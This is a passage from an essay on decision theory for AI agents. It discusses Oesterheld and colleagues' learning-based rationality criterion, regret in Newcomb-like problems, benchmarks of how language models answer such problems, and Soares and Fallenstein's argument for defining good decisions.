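The criterion also works in a problem Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent can take a guaranteed 0.5 or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5 in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic and knows every logical fact, including its own choice. If it knows it will take the 0.5, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it knows it will take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the 0.5. No agent with this knowledge can choose the option it knows to be best.

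Research on learning agents often uses regret as the standard instead. Here, regret is how much more the agent would have earned by always taking the better of the two options, with each round's payoffs held fixed. The usual requirement is that average regret shrinks to zero, but a deterministic agent can't achieve this in the Simplified Adversarial Offer.

| Share of rounds in which the agent takes the 0.5 | Agent's average reward | Always taking the 0.5 | Always taking the other option | Average regret |
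|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Average regret can't fall below 0.25, and an agent that reaches this minimum earns half as much as one that always takes the 0.5. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 almost every time, because a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.5 for doing so is always correct. This gives it the highest average reward any deterministic agent can get in this problem, even though its regret never shrinks.

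Agents can meet the regret standard if they have a source of randomness that the environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues admit that artificial agents nearly always have such a source in practice, because predicting their random choices would require knowing their code, exact internal state and inputs. They still object to regret as a standard, because lowering regret can mean earning less reward.

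The example is a version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes one box with probability p, taking one box pays 1/4 + p/2 and taking both pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because taking both would have paid 1. An agent that always takes both earns 0.25 and has no regret. The causal theorist will reply that the agent that took one box did pass up 0.25. But regret is calculated by holding the forecast fixed while comparing actions, as value-based learners do in policy-dependent environments, so it isn't a neutral way to grade heuristics.

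### What the criterion doesn't decide

Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion isn't neutral either. They say that it generally agrees with EDT, and that agents that meet it learn to take one box. This is because the criterion ignores the rewards of options the agent didn't take, while the causal theorist's argument depends on the extra $1,000 that taking both boxes would have paid.

The criterion also rules out always paying in counterfactual mugging, even though that is the best policy in advance. Suppose an agent plays the game in every round, with rewards in dollars, and always pays after tails. After heads, it always gets $10,000, so it can't keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises this amount. After tails, refusing always costs nothing, so its estimate must be at least zero. Its estimates therefore average at least $5,000, but it earns only $4,950 on average, so it overestimates.

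When two such agents play each other, the criterion allows many outcomes and doesn't favour one over another. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent must average at least 1, which it can guarantee by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can come as close as we like to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than 1 on average. They could almost always cooperate and get about 2 each. They could also both cooperate about 60% of the time and have only the second agent cooperate the rest of the time, so that the first gets about 2.4 and the second about 1.2.

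The most serious limitation for someone grading a real heuristic is that the requirements apply only in the limit. An agent can choose badly for its first billion rounds and still meet them, so no finite test can show that it fails. The criterion is also based only on the reward in the current round, which excludes plans that sacrifice something now for a later benefit. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge both restrictions and argue that no theory could specify the best way to use ten hours of computing time on any given problem.

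### Language models and Newcomb-like problems

Researchers have already had to assess heuristics without an agreed definition of a good decision. Language models learn from text and have no explicit decision theory programmed in, but they will answer questions about Newcomb's problem and act in similar situations.

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about such problems. According to the LessWrong post *Every Major LLM Is a 1 Box Smoking Thirder*, they found that models that did better on decision theory questions and general ability tests were also more likely to take one box. In June 2025, another LessWrong user found that every model they tried took one box.

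The models tested in the post, which were current in early 2026, took one box and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. They also answered one third in Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what probability someone should give to a coin having landed heads when they may have been woken before and forgotten it. CDT would have taken both boxes. But FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, and so does EDT if it uses the tickle defence, so we can't tell from these answers whether the models are closer to FDT or EDT. The puzzles are also famous, and a model could repeat a popular answer without having any general method.

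DTBench, a benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests ability and attitudes separately. According to Epoch AI, 407 of its 537 questions, most of them written by Oesterheld, have objectively correct answers. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and don't count towards the accuracy that Epoch AI reports. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem can still agree on what EDT recommends if the predictor is right 50.04% of the time. With the usual prizes, it recommends taking both boxes, because it favours one box only when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

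Attitudes are harder to interpret. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. This may not be evidence for EDT, because more capable models may also have absorbed more of the writing that favours it.

The score needs careful interpretation. Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Cooper thinks EDT, its updateless version and FDT all give the same answer to 13 of them, so the model wasn't departing from EDT in favour of FDT on those questions. Ordinary EDT differed from both of the others on only two questions. Cooper left out another 16 partly non-EDT responses because the questions were "confounded", meaning that someone could give the supposed CDT answer without accepting CDT.

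The discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*, another LessWrong post, includes an example of a confounded question. An AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT. Must the assistant warn her? Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But an assistant that favoured EDT could also think it had no duty to warn her.

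### Choices that are wrong on any theory

Kundu and colleagues tested how models act instead of asking for their views. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. They collected ten responses for each decision. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

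Six models cooperated more as the score rose, and began to cooperate every time at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its responses at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

Without a correct theory, nobody can say whether GPT 5.4 mini's defection at 100% was a mistake. A causal theorist would call it the right answer. Even an evidentialist needs to know what the score means. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so an EDT agent cooperates when b is above 50%. If the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice instead, the threshold is 75%. Kundu and colleagues found that models which reasoned this way usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect.

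Other choices are mistakes under both EDT and CDT. In some runs, the researchers told the models that the similarity score came from random die rolls or coin tosses. Such a score gives no information about how the other player will choose, so it shouldn't affect the decision under either theory. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised this, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Neither theory supports Haiku's pattern of choices. It defected at a score of 100% when the score was not explained, but cooperated at high scores when it was, even if the explanation was that the score was random.

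We can also check whether a model's beliefs are accurate. When Kundu and colleagues showed models another model's answers and reasoning, the models usually rated that model as very similar to themselves. On one set of difficult exam questions, they gave high similarity ratings even though their own answers often differed from the other model's. An evidentialist who overestimates similarity will cooperate too often by EDT's own standard.

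Average payoffs are a less reliable measure. Two models get 1 each if both defect and 2 each if both cooperate. The models averaged 1.73 when the researchers calculated similarity from answers to moral questions, and 1.02 when they used the exam questions. The moral questions therefore look like a better basis for cooperation, but a causal theorist would say that every model that cooperated gave up 1. Kundu and colleagues don't claim to settle which choices are rational. They tested mostly smaller or cheaper models, so their results may not apply to the strongest ones.

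### Whether programmers need the definition

The simplest objection to Soares and Fallenstein's project is that programmers have built very capable systems without defining a good decision. The first dangerously powerful systems may also be collections of learned habits that hardly resemble an ideal agent comparing policies by expected utility. If so, a theory of ideal agents might not help us much to predict what those systems will do.

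Soares and Fallenstein anticipated part of this in 2014. They agreed that practice often comes before theory, and that causal reasoning might be good enough to build a system smarter than humans. But they questioned whether we could trust such a system. They argued that if we have to evaluate its heuristics before we can state the problem they are meant to solve, we have to rely on our intuitions. They considered this unacceptable when mistakes could kill people.

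The results from language models partly support them. People's intuitions conflict about whether to defect against a near copy, and further tests won't show which intuition is right. But the same experiments exposed errors that people can recognise without a definition, such as cooperating because of a random score. Programmers could correct many such errors while the dispute continues.

A definition of a good decision also wouldn't give us as much confidence in a language model as the game tree gave us in a chess program. Soares and Fallenstein say that we need to understand both what problem a system should solve and why that system will solve it. A chess programmer wrote the search and could see how it approximated the tree. A definition would let us mark a language model's answer to each test question right or wrong, but it wouldn't explain how the model reached its answers, so we would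 still lack a reason to expect good answers to other questions.

Another suggestion is to leave the question to the system. An agent that rewrites itself by its original standard can keep that standard's faults, as the CDT agent did when it faced predictions based on its old code. Soares and Fallenstein consider a less direct approach, in which the system works out which decision theory humans would have wanted with more time to think. They note that we would first have to trust the system to make that decision well, and they aren't sure present decision theory is good enough even for this.

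They compare the problem with delegating research on probability. We could ask an intelligent system for better approximations to Bayesian reasoning, because we know what Bayesian reasoning is. Before anyone understood probability theory, it would have been much harder to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" and tell whether the system had understood the task.

Delegation may still be more promising than this comparison suggests. A system could give its arguments along with its answer, and checking an argument is often easier than finding one. Even a system we didn't fully trust might point out a contradiction we had missed. But if it recommended EDT because agents that follow EDT end up richer, we would still have to decide whether wealth was a fair test.

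### What a definition must supply before anyone can grade a heuristic

- **Actions and observations.** It must specify which events in the description of a machine count as its actions and which count as its observations. Otherwise, we can't tell whether the machine overlooked a better option or never had one.
- **Consequences.** It must give the probability of each outcome for every option, including those the program will never take.
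- **The thing it ranks.** It must state whether it ranks actions, policies or whole programs.
- **A starting point for the probabilities.** It must specify whose probabilities to use, and from what time.
- **The basis of each prediction.** It must say whether a predictor responds to the agent's code, its reputation, its designer or something else, because this determines which changes to a heuristic would also change the forecast.
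- **Limits on computation.** It must say how much time and memory the heuristic may use. A program shouldn't lose marks for failing to calculate a digit of π that no machine could reach.
- **A measure of error.** It must say how much each mistake costs and how much weight each kind of problem gets. Two heuristics may fail in different places, and a list of correct answers doesn't tell us which failures matter more.
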